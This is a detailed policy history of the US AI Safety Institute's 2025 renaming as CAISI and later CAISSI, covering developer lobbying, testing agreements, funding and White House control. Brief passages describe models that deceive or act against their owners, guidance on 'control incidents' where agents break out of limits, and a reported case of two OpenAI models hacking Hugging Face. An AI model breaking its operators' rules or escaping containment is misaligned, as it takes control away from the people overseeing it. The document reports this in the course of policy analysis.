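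None of Lutnick's six tasks clearly covers a model that acts against its owner's wishes, so Clark was asking Congress to fund a broader center than the one the administration had announced. No other developer is known to have come as close to objecting to the narrower mandate, though Clark did not present his request as a criticism.

His support grew firmer in the autumn. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee dated 10 September, Clark (2025) said Anthropic was "very supportive" of the center's mandate to test foreign rivals' systems. He repeated the company's March requests to the White House for expert staff and classified computing. He also asked Congress to authorize the center permanently, which Anthropic had not asked the White House to support. The new request may reflect the audience, since only Congress can authorize the center.

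There is no known public statement about the June renaming from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI or their executives. A short post by a member of their policy staff may have been missed, but reporters would probably have quoted any strong support or opposition from the companies. CIO Dive quoted two trade associations and no developer, and said the news had drawn less attention than a proposal then before Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

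The proposed moratorium on state AI laws may partly explain the companies' lack of comment on the renaming. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had all asked for relief from state laws in March, and the Senate was about to vote on the moratorium in June. The renaming, by contrast, took nothing from the companies and required nothing of them. OpenAI's trade association did comment, and OpenAI itself had more reason to do so than the other companies because the center resembled the redesigned institute it had proposed.

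### Associations that saw continuity

BSA (2025), a software association whose members included OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the "transformation" of the institute the day after Lutnick announced it. Aaron Cooper, its head of global policy, said the center could bring clarity and consistency to the country's approach to AI testing. He particularly liked having one main contact in the government, and noted that the center would build on NIST's expertise. Two weeks earlier, BSA had recommended keeping a group of government staff working on AI science, and it now had reason to think the administration would.

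ITI had led both 2024 letters asking Congress to authorize the institute. Courtney Lang, its vice president of policy, told CIO Dive that the continued emphasis on voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security. She urged the administration to work with Congress to give the center and NIST "the necessary resources". Neither association is known to have complained about the loss of the word "safety", which is consistent with the mostly commercial case they had made for the institute in July 2024.

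Americans for Responsible Innovation, ITI's partner in those letters, also saw the change as good news. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted the group's president, Brad Carson, as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited the continuation to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. He saw the center's work on testing models and finding security flaws as a sign that the administration understood innovation and security had to go together. His remaining concern was whether the center would have enough resources and authority.

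Carson had reasons to describe the change favorably. His group had spent months trying to save the institute, so its survival was a success for them, and praise was more likely than complaint to persuade the administration to fund the center. But the list of tasks supports his description, since employees who tested models for biological risks before the renaming could have continued afterward.

The administration's budget plans were less reassuring. Axios had suggested in late May that the administration's spending on NIST would reveal more about its priorities than a new name. MacKenzie noted that the president's budget outline for the next year would maintain funding for AI research, but the administration also wanted to cut NIST's overall budget. The two plans were compatible, because an agency can protect its AI research while shrinking elsewhere, but they did not specify how many testers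 the center could employ.

### Critics who saw a loss

Other observers thought the new name reflected a real change in priorities. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that security is a narrower goal than safety, because officials can define and measure a security flaw, whereas safety also includes long-term risks and harm to society. They asked who would now define the center's standards, and what would happen to the safety protocols the institute was created to develop. They also thought the administration had listened to companies such as OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and ignored the public. By their count, close to 94 percent of civil society groups that commented on the Action Plan had focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. They classed 41 percent of the large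 technology companies' submissions as supporting "accelerationism", meaning faster development with fewer restrictions.

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive and the senior member of the group, had been more positive a month earlier. The day after the announcement, his *From safety to secure innovation* called the commitment to standards "reassuring" and said the center kept some of the institute's core aims. He wanted Congress to authorize and fund the center permanently, and ended by wondering whether security would be enough.

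Critics have a stronger case about the work the institute might have gone on to do than about its existing work. The center kept the institute's tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and the institute had never covered the ordinary uses of chatbots, where many of the harms that concern civil society groups arise. The change in mandate was the more serious loss. The first principle of the institute's strategic vision, which Carvão quotes, was that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". Staff who wanted to study models that deceive or disobey people could no longer cite the institute's name or mission to justify the work, and would have to argue that such behavior was a demonstrable risk to national security.

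### Comparing the statement with the requests made in March

Several of the tasks Lutnick set match requests in the developers' Action Plan submissions. The comparison below leaves out Meta, because the published accounts of its submission include no request about testing, and xAI, because it does not seem to have made a submission.

| Request in March 2025 | Developers | The June statement |
|---|---|---|
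| Keep the institute in the Commerce Department | Anthropic | Included, under a new name |
| Continue government testing for national security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Included, as voluntary testing |
| Develop voluntary standards or guidelines | Google, Microsoft | Included |
| Test foreign models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Included |
| Give companies one point of contact | OpenAI | Included, for testing and research |
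| Get other countries to accept American tests | Google | Absent, though the center would resist foreign regulation |
| Provide classified computing or intelligence | Anthropic, OpenAI | Absent; the center would lead unclassified tests |
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Absent |

The new mandate most closely matched the companies' requests where they had asked the government to continue existing work. The institute was already testing models and writing voluntary guidance, so the administration could have met these requests without considering them. The mandate did not include the requests that would have brought the companies the most new benefits, such as relief from state laws and access to classified intelligence.

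OpenAI has the best claim to have influenced the center's design, because the June statement included two things the company had proposed in March, a single point of contact and a search for back doors. Carvão and colleagues linked the new center to OpenAI's proposal because the two were similar, but they did not show that Lutnick or his staff had used it. Lutnick's version was also much narrower, since he limited the contact role to testing and research.

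The administration had its own reasons for most of the changes. Lutnick had called for light-touch AI standards in January, before the White House asked for ideas. In Paris in February, Vance had urged other governments to take a "deregulatory" approach to AI, so the instruction to oppose foreign rules matched existing policy. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January had given Washington an obvious reason to examine Chinese models. A year later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, was still celebrating the decision to replace the institute, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026).

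Some members of Congress had been moving in the same direction. In December 2024, a House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu recommended strengthening the science of AI evaluation and standards, as Obernolte recalled in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. Obernolte and Todd Young had been open to a new name for the institute since February. Carvão wrote that the June announcement was consistent with what congressional staff and others had told him in April.

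Britain had also set a precedent by renaming its own institute in February. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Britain signed a deal with Anthropic at the same time to help improve public services. Anthropic had already worked with a government that made this change, which may be one reason the American version did not seem to trouble it.

Many people wanted similar things, so the resemblance between a submission and the statement cannot show who influenced whom. The companies may have confirmed plans that officials already had, or helped Lutnick's staff defend the institute's work inside the administration. Drafts of the announcement or accounts of private meetings could show which of these happened.

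### What the Action Plan added in July

The White House gave the center more work on 23 July, when it published the Action Plan. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the center's tasks included:

- testing Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points
- helping to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- writing guidance for federal agencies on testing the AI systems they use, and holding meetings on testing at least twice a year
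- working with other agencies and American developers to protect the developers from hackers and disloyal employees
- helping to write security standards for data centers that handle military and intelligence work
- joining a research program, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, on understanding and controlling AI systems and making them harder to manipulate

The DARPA program restored some of what had seemed to be missing in June. The stated reason for the research was that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Kelly had said much the same about the institute's research in 2024. Research on controlling AI systems could also cover the kind of behavior Clark had described to the House committee. The White House presented the program as a way to make AI reliable enough for defense and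 did not call it safety work.

Other parts of the plan were more political. Clark had told the House committee that R1 was biased towards the Chinese government's views, so the center's review of Chinese models addressed something testers had observed. But the White House also told NIST, the center's parent agency, to edit its own guidance to suit the administration by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risk.

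Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as the technology industry's dream, judging by the "glowing reactions". But the developers mostly praised other parts of it. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes four of the seven frontier developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Amazon supported "consistent standards" for secure and responsible AI, which could refer to the center's work or to Amazon's wish for fewer differences between state laws. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, praised the plan for creating the right regulatory environment for companies to invest. On Fox News, he also called the announcement "incredibly important" for jobs and national security, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. xAI welcomed the removal of "regulatory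 barriers" in what seems to be its first public comment on the policy.

The passages the White House chose from these three do not mention the center. This is only weak evidence that they were indifferent to it, because the White House collected compliments and shortened some of them. Its extract from Anthropic's statement also omits the center, though Anthropic had praised it by name. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear in the collection, and there is no known comment from any of them that July on the center's new tasks.

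The firms' trade associations said little more about the center. TechNet thanked the administration for working with industry on best practices and said the plan included many of TechNet's March recommendations, but did not name the center. Paul Lekas of SIIA, who had strongly supported the institute in 2024, praised the plan's support for innovation, security and worker training. In the White House collection, only BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, mentioned the center. She said the plan reinforced the role of the center and NIST in developing standards and ways to test AI.

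Some advocacy groups paid closer attention to the AI Action Plan's provisions on testing. In *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), Carson said the plan would increase oversight of AI while avoiding firm rules. He welcomed its provisions on testing, biosecurity and understanding how models work, but worried about its attempt to discourage state laws. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the plan a missed opportunity overall, but counted its support for AI testing among the few good parts.

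Iyer also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who admired the plan but warned that a future administration could easily undo much of it. The center faced the same risk because Congress still had not authorized it. In January 2026 Obernolte said he planned to introduce a bill to authorize the center, according to Roll Call.

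## What lobbying records show about private contacts

Lobbying disclosures do not show that any frontier developer privately tried to save the institute. Anthropic lobbied on matters involving NIST from the spring of 2025 to the end of the year, but its filings do not record what it asked for. OpenAI and Google disclosed even less that relates to the institute. The law requires so little detail that a company could have argued hard for the institute in private and left almost no trace.

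### What companies have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must file a report with Congress every quarter. The company discloses its total lobbying spending, to the nearest $10,000, and chooses general subjects from a list of codes, such as CPI for the computer industry. Under each code, it describes the specific issues, names the lobbyists who worked on them, and lists the houses of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. Outside firms that lobby for the company file their own reports.

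The form does not require a company to state its position, so a company that wanted Congress to double NIST's budget could describe the issue in the same words as one that wanted to abolish the agency. The company also does not have to give the date of a meeting, the officials who attended or what anyone said. *AI Lobby Expands* adds that the reports do not show how much of an organization's lobbying concerned AI. Lobbyists may volunteer more detail, and at least one has reported working to get the center authorized and funded.

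Lobbying reports omit some private conversations. The law generally counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a company would not normally list a chief executive who occasionally calls a cabinet secretary. The companies also did not have to report their Action Plan submissions, because replies to a published request for comments don't count as lobbying contacts.

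### Anthropic's report for April to June 2025

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the second quarter covers the months when House Democrats were warning of more layoffs at NIST and Lutnick renamed the institute. Rachel Appleton, one of the company's lobbyists, signed it on 1 August, so it is probably the amended version, for which Legilist, a website that compiles lobbying disclosures, lists spending of $920,000.

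Anthropic listed the same 11 lines of issues under two codes, one for the computer industry and one for science and technology. The last line covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National AI Research Resource, "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Governance" and infrastructure. Another line is "Commerce Justice and Science Appropriations", the annual spending bill that funds NIST. Four lobbyists worked on these issues and contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the White House science office.

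Anyone trying to protect the institute would have had reason to raise these subjects with these offices, but Anthropic named neither the institute nor the center, and each entry could have other explanations. In March, Anthropic had asked the White House to have NIST write security standards for data centers, so its lobbyists might have been discussing those. The spending bill also funds the Bureau of Industry and Security, for which the company had requested more money.

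The list of agencies is no more conclusive, because a company gives one list for each subject code, not for each issue. Anthropic could have filed this same report if its lobbyist had met a Commerce official to ask the department to keep the institute's testers. It could also have done so if that meeting had been entirely about chip exports and its lobbyists had mentioned NIST only to a Senate aide.

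Anthropic had already asked the White House, in its March letter, to preserve the institute, so its lobbyists very probably also argued for preserving it if the subject came up. That inference rests on the letter, because the filing shows only that Anthropic lobbied on NIST.

### Anthropic before and after that report

The first quarter of 2025 matters more, because it included the dismissals at NIST and Anthropic's request to preserve the institute. Axios (2025) reported that Anthropic spent $360,000 on lobbying that quarter, up from $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024, and talked to lawmakers about export controls, national security and procurement standards. "National security" could include the institute's tests. Axios did not mention NIST, but it summarized the filing in a single sentence.

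Anthropic's spending then more than doubled in the second quarter. The institute probably accounts for little of this increase, since Anthropic was also lobbying on export controls and on the AI provisions of Trump's main budget bill.

Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying filings, reported that Anthropic spent $1.01 million on lobbying in the third quarter, with NIST and AI safety standards among the issues. It also described an "emphasis on NIST funding" as part of Anthropic's strategy, but that is Legis1's interpretation. In the second and fourth quarters, Anthropic listed NIST and the spending bill as separate items, and did not connect them or ask for any amount of funding.

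Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 uses the same wording about NIST and lists the same spending bill. The company's lobbyists again contacted Congress, the White House Office and the Commerce Department.

Anthropic no longer listed NIST in the first quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026). It did list "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could easily include the center. But it was unusually specific about the government's budget, naming the Census Bureau, the Food and Drug Administration, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and an Energy Department AI program called the Genesis Mission. Since it left out NIST, it probably did not lobby much for NIST's funding that quarter. Its lobbyists also did not report contacting the Commerce Department.

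They contacted the department again in the second quarter, when Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying and AI safety standards were among its main issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). By then Congress and the White House were considering much broader rules for AI, so the spending is weak evidence of how much Anthropic cared about the center.

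### OpenAI's general descriptions

OpenAI described its lobbying in much vaguer terms. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending. The entire description of the issues under science and technology is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy". The company's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Labor departments. The report does not name any bill or mention NIST, the institute or the center.

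OpenAI's lobbying report does not mention the center, but the company did raise it with the White House that quarter. In his letter of 27 October, Chris Lehane asked the administration to give the center all the staff and equipment it needed. The omission is therefore almost useless as evidence that OpenAI had no opinion about the center.

OpenAI spent $560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, on topics that included AI and copyright, according to Axios. For the third quarter, Legis1 mentions four bills that OpenAI lobbied on, covering subjects such as election deepfakes and AI model transparency. None would have authorized the center. The two bills that would have authorized the institute had lapsed in January, so OpenAI could not simply have kept lobbying for them.

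OpenAI had publicly endorsed one of those bills in 2024, when Anna Makanju, then its vice president of global affairs, spoke in support of the institute (Li, *OpenAI supports legislation to shape the future of AI*). It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other developer named the authorizing bills in its lobbying reports for late 2024.

### Google's long list

Google's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025 lists lobbying under 18 subject codes, on issues ranging from online advertising to the opioid crisis. It names dozens of bills but does not name NIST or the institute.

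The closest entries include the EPIC Act, a bill to create a private foundation that would support NIST, and "Continuing Appropriations for FY2025", the temporary budget that funded NIST along with most of the government. Google also listed "Generative AI safety and privacy issues", but under consumer protection, next to bills on children's safety online.

Google's report does not mention the institute, and this omission is stronger evidence than the one in OpenAI's report because Google described its other interests so precisely. Google's registered lobbyists probably put little effort into defending the institute during the months when it was most in danger. They also reported contacting only Congress, although the Commerce Department and the White House were making the decisions about NIST's staff.

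Senior Google executives could have discussed the institute with either of them, and the company's lobbying report would probably not show it. In 2020 Google moved its lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services, which took senior executives' own lobbying out of the company's disclosures, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report*. Google said the change was technical and complied fully with the law. William Luneburg, a law professor quoted in the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, called it "a shell game that the Act doesn't permit".

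### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

It is unclear whether Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or xAI named the institute or the center in their lobbying reports for 2025. The first three had enough people to lobby on it. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counted 63 lobbyists who worked on AI issues for Microsoft that year, 55 for Meta and 48 for Amazon. The group searched the filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles and data centers, so a lobbyist who worked only on electricity for data centers would count the same as one who worked on model testing.

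Press summaries of later reports add little. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Microsoft lobbied on taxes, digital trade, software patents, copyright and AI in education, while Meta's subjects included data privacy and encryption. The article does not mention the center in connection with either company, but it gives only highlights from long lists. No known account of xAI's lobbying mentions the institute or the center.

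### Reported meetings and released documents

The most relevant press report of a private meeting concerns OpenAI. In March 2025, Lehane was at the White House discussing a memo on the company's priorities, according to an Axios story that the Revolving Door Project summarizes. These included preemption of state AI laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, but not the institute.

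These were also the main subjects of OpenAI's Action Plan submission that month, so Lehane may have raised his idea of redesigning the institute too. Nobody has reported that he asked officials to protect its staff.

No known press report describes a frontier developer privately asking the Commerce Department, the White House or Congress to spare the institute. The accounts of private resistance to the cuts name only Republican senators.

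Reporters learned in May 2025 that Anthropic was privately lobbying Congress against preemption. If the company had campaigned as hard for the institute, some of the same people would probably have heard about it. This is only a modest reason to doubt that it did, because preemption was a much bigger story and the administration had a motive to complain about Anthropic's part in it.

Emails and calendars from the Commerce Department could show what the developers told officials about the institute. Anyone can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act, but no released documents are known to show what was said. *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*, by the journalist Kyle Wiggers (2024), sought records of OpenAI's lobbying only for the tax years 2020 to 2023, before the institute was in danger.

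## Testing agreements and funding requests under the new name, 2025 to 2026

By May 2026, five of the seven frontier developers had agreed to let the government test their models, up from two in 2024. They did less to secure the center's budget. Anthropic signed a letter in May 2025 asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work, but there is no sign that any frontier developer signed a similar letter in April 2026. None of them seems to have objected that autumn, when the White House took closer control of the center.

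### Security work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

On 25 September 2025, less than four months after the renaming, the center announced that it had been looking for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's most advanced systems. According to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute took part, and both companies published posts about the "concrete security improvements" they had made as a result. The center did not describe the flaws or their severity in its announcement and referred readers to the companies' websites.

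The center also said it had been helping American developers with security "for the last year". That year began soon after OpenAI and Anthropic signed their 2024 agreements and included Kelly's departure, the threatened layoffs and the renaming. The center did not say which developers it had helped throughout, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the only ones with announced agreements. Both probably kept working with the center's staff while the staff's jobs were at risk, though the work may have slowed in February and March.

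The center credited Trump's Action Plan with giving it this task, although by its own account the work had begun about ten months before the plan came out. The companies' posts helped the center argue that it was useful. When a company tells its customers about flaws that a government tester found, it gives them a reason to value the tester. The company also takes a small risk of embarrassment, which is smaller once it has fixed the flaws.

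### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind. Like the 2024 agreements, they cover joint research and tests before and after a model's release. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

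Developers often gave the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a model has been trained to refuse questions about biological weapons, testers who get the public version will mostly learn how reliably it refuses. With the refusals removed, they can find out what the model knows, and so how much damage it could do if someone stole it or got around its safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests and give their views through the TRAINS Taskforce.

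Handing over an unreleased model without its safeguards takes more trust than signing a letter. The agreements were consistent with what Google and Microsoft had told the White House in March 2025. They were a bigger change for xAI, which had avoided close involvement with the institute.

The companies may also have signed because they wanted federal contracts or hoped to avoid stricter rules, whatever they thought of the center. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the Pentagon had recently made deals with large technology firms and that officials were worried about the misuse of increasingly capable models. Anthropic was talking to the government about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

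The administration also wanted these agreements, so by May 2026 a company could please the White House by signing with the center, whereas defending the institute in early 2025 had risked annoying it. The agreements therefore show that Google, Microsoft and xAI were willing to have the government test their models, but not that they would have taken a political risk to keep the government's testers.

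Amazon and Meta were not part of the announcement. Amazon's absence is more surprising because it had supported such testing in its Action Plan submission.

### What changed for OpenAI and Anthropic

The center also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. It did not name the partners, but MeriTalk identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The talks probably finished after July 2025, because the new terms reflected the Action Plan. It is unclear whether the security work announced that September was done under the old or new terms.

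The center did not say which terms it had changed. It may have added classified testing, since NIST wrote that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". Both companies had asked for something like this in March 2025, but Lutnick mentioned only unclassified tests in his mandate that June. If NIST was describing all five agreements, the companies had now received part of what they asked for. But the 2024 agreements may already have allowed classified testing.

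The purposes of the agreements were more obviously connected to the Action Plan. They now included helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which matched the center's duty to compare American and foreign AI. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic objected to this change, though a developer could object that it had agreed to a safety test and was now contributing to an assessment of national strength. Both companies had supported government testing of foreign models in 2025.

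The agreements were voluntary, so both companies could have left during the renegotiation. They stayed, which suggests that they could accept the new priorities, though not necessarily that they preferred them.

### Letters to Congress about money

In May 2025, before the renaming, Anthropic signed a letter to the House about NIST's fiscal 2026 funding, alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carnegie Mellon University and others. The signatories called fully funding NIST's work on responsible AI innovation an "urgent priority", according to the text published by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025).

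The letter helps clarify Anthropic's vague lobbying report for that spring, because it shows that in the same quarter the company wanted Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. Anthropic publicly supported the agency's budget before anyone knew whether the institute would survive.

The following winter, Congress raised NIST's funding from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion in the fiscal 2026 spending bill and allowed up to $55 million for the agency's AI research and measurement, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group said it had led a letter the previous year with two dozen signatories, including AI companies. This was probably the letter Anthropic signed. The bill also raised funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security by 25 percent, to $235 million, as Anthropic and Google had wanted.

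Little of NIST's increase seems to have reached the center. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The center's work had meanwhile grown. NIST lists a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and a deal to help the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement.

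In April 2026 a coalition wrote to the House again, this time asking it to fund both NIST and the center in fiscal 2027 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories described NIST as a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards and said the funding would support American competitiveness through "the AI Action Plan and other Administration priorities".

The 2026 signatories asked for money for the center by name, a bolder choice than that of the eight groups that wrote to Lutnick in March 2025, who had avoided the institute's name. The Action Plan had made naming the center safer. In both letters the signatories presented NIST's work as part of Trump's own program, but the 2025 groups had to cite an executive order from his first term, while the 2026 coalition could cite the Action Plan, published nine months earlier.

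Neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer appears to have signed the 2026 letter. This fits Anthropic's lobbying report for the first quarter of 2026, which no longer listed NIST. The company was in a dispute with the administration that spring, so the organizers may have thought its name would do more harm than good, or Anthropic may have been busy with larger problems.

The center's budget was also in less danger from the White House than before. In a June budget presentation, NIST (2026) said the administration had requested an extra $17 million for AI in fiscal 2027, partly to expand the center's work. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or about 14 percent, and the House's draft would cut them slightly more. Companies that valued NIST's other research therefore had more reason to complain about the plan than companies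 that cared only about model testing.

### Bills to authorize the center

More money would not protect the center from being reorganized or closed, and several members of Congress still wanted to establish it in law. On 26 February, Senator Young's office (2026) published statements supporting a new Future of AI Innovation Act. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised its support for NIST's standards and for testing at the national laboratories. Another supporter argued that American leadership in AI was "institutional, not just industrial". OpenAI had endorsed the 2024 version, but it is unclear whether any frontier developer, including OpenAI, endorsed this one.

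In June the House science committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also authorize the center. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, supported amendments to raise the center's authorized funding and said the figure should perhaps be higher still. In 2024 the main Republican complaint about the center's predecessor had been that it was a step towards over-regulation.

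The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the broader draft that also contained preemption, included the center in its first part, directly after the definitions. In its own June proposal, OpenAI asked Congress to authorize the center. That request is better evidence of how much the center mattered to OpenAI than Lehane's praise for the draft, which could have been for the preemption the company also wanted. Anthropic had made the same request the previous September, without tying it to preemption.

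### Changes of leadership and a confidential framework

The center lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, left within a week of his appointment in April. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, cites sources who told The Washington Post that the administration had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). He gave no public reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

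During these months the administration gave the center no obvious part in some of its most important decisions about frontier models. In June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Lutnick lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after saying he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. In July the White House started a program called Gold Eagle to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The White House named several agencies as participants but not the center, according to Сизов.

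Anthropic's testing agreement did not protect it from the June directive. The company had let the center test its models since 2024, but the center's parent department still took two of them off the market. Reich had thought that government testing might help shield a company from blame after a disaster, but in this case the government acted because it was worried about what a model might do.

In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The center has a role in it, but outsiders could not see what that role was. On 7 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process were confidential. More than a month later, CBS News found that the White House had still not released the framework.

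The secrecy makes the developers' conduct harder to judge. The 2024 agreements were also voluntary, but NIST had at least announced which companies would give it access and at what stage. Outsiders do not know whether companies made stronger promises under the August framework, such as waiting for test results before a release, so they cannot criticize weak promises or check whether companies kept strong ones. There are good reasons to keep some details of weapons tests secret, but they do not obviously apply to the rules on when a company must submit a model.

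In late September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies followed the pact.

### The second renaming

The center's second new name came from a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order directed federal agencies to use the new term and its abbreviation, "SI", in official documents and communications. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed their own accord on super intelligence the same day.

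NIST last edited its main page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, the day after the order. By 12 October Reuters was using the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The exact date of the renaming is unclear, but the order almost certainly led to it.

The order explains the words "super intelligence" but not the rest of the name. The June 2025 name listed "standards" before "innovation", and the new one reverses them. The switch could reflect the administration's priorities, or someone may have wanted an abbreviation close to the old one. Since the center's duties barely changed, the new name matters much less than the first renaming, when Lutnick also gave the center a different mandate.

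In late May, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the institute's advisory consortium, which became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The agency said the group would now focus on innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out the Action Plan, according to The National (2026).

### Closer control by the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized the story and added that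 neither the White House nor the department could immediately be reached for comment.

A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Kratsios and Cairncross, to help manage the center six months before, in about April. If so, they already had a say in it when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May. The companies may not have known this, but they knew that the first person chosen to direct the center had lasted less than a week.

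In November two former government officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same plan. Neither is evidence that the White House changed a test result.

ABC News reported critics' fears that the White House could politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan experts would do this work. Others thought the center might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The center's weakness in the summer gives this view some support, because decisions about Anthropic's models and Gold Eagle went ahead without it playing a visible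 part.

According to the same story, the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the center no longer released reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Earlier in 2026, it had published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June.

The center continued to publish guidance. In October it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. The document advises companies to monitor agents for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted activity, strengthen containment before restarting, notify the government and share information with the public. In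 late November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model's help than without it.

The October guidance covered a risk that Lutnick had left out of the center's mandate in June 2025. It defined a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules. Jack Clark of Anthropic had urged Congress to have the center test for such risks. After two of OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was much easier to argue that the risk was demonstrable.

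The center was still telling companies how to handle dangerous models, but it was telling the public less about which models were dangerous. This makes its independence harder to judge, because if only the White House and the developer see its results, nobody else can tell whether it treats a politically favored company more gently than others.

No frontier developer appears to have commented publicly on the reported move to the White House or on the halt in reports. Their silence is hard to interpret, because a developer might welcome a tester that keeps bad results private but also fear that the White House would use those results against it. Anthropic had particular reason to fear this after the events of June.

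In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called for an independent standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. As Sizov pointed out, the government had created the center for much the same purpose. Hassabis proposed this two months after Google DeepMind signed its agreement with the center and three months before the reports about the White House, so he was not responding to those reports. FINRA gets its money from the firms it oversees, and a similar body for AI would depend less on the White House but more on the companies whose models it tested.
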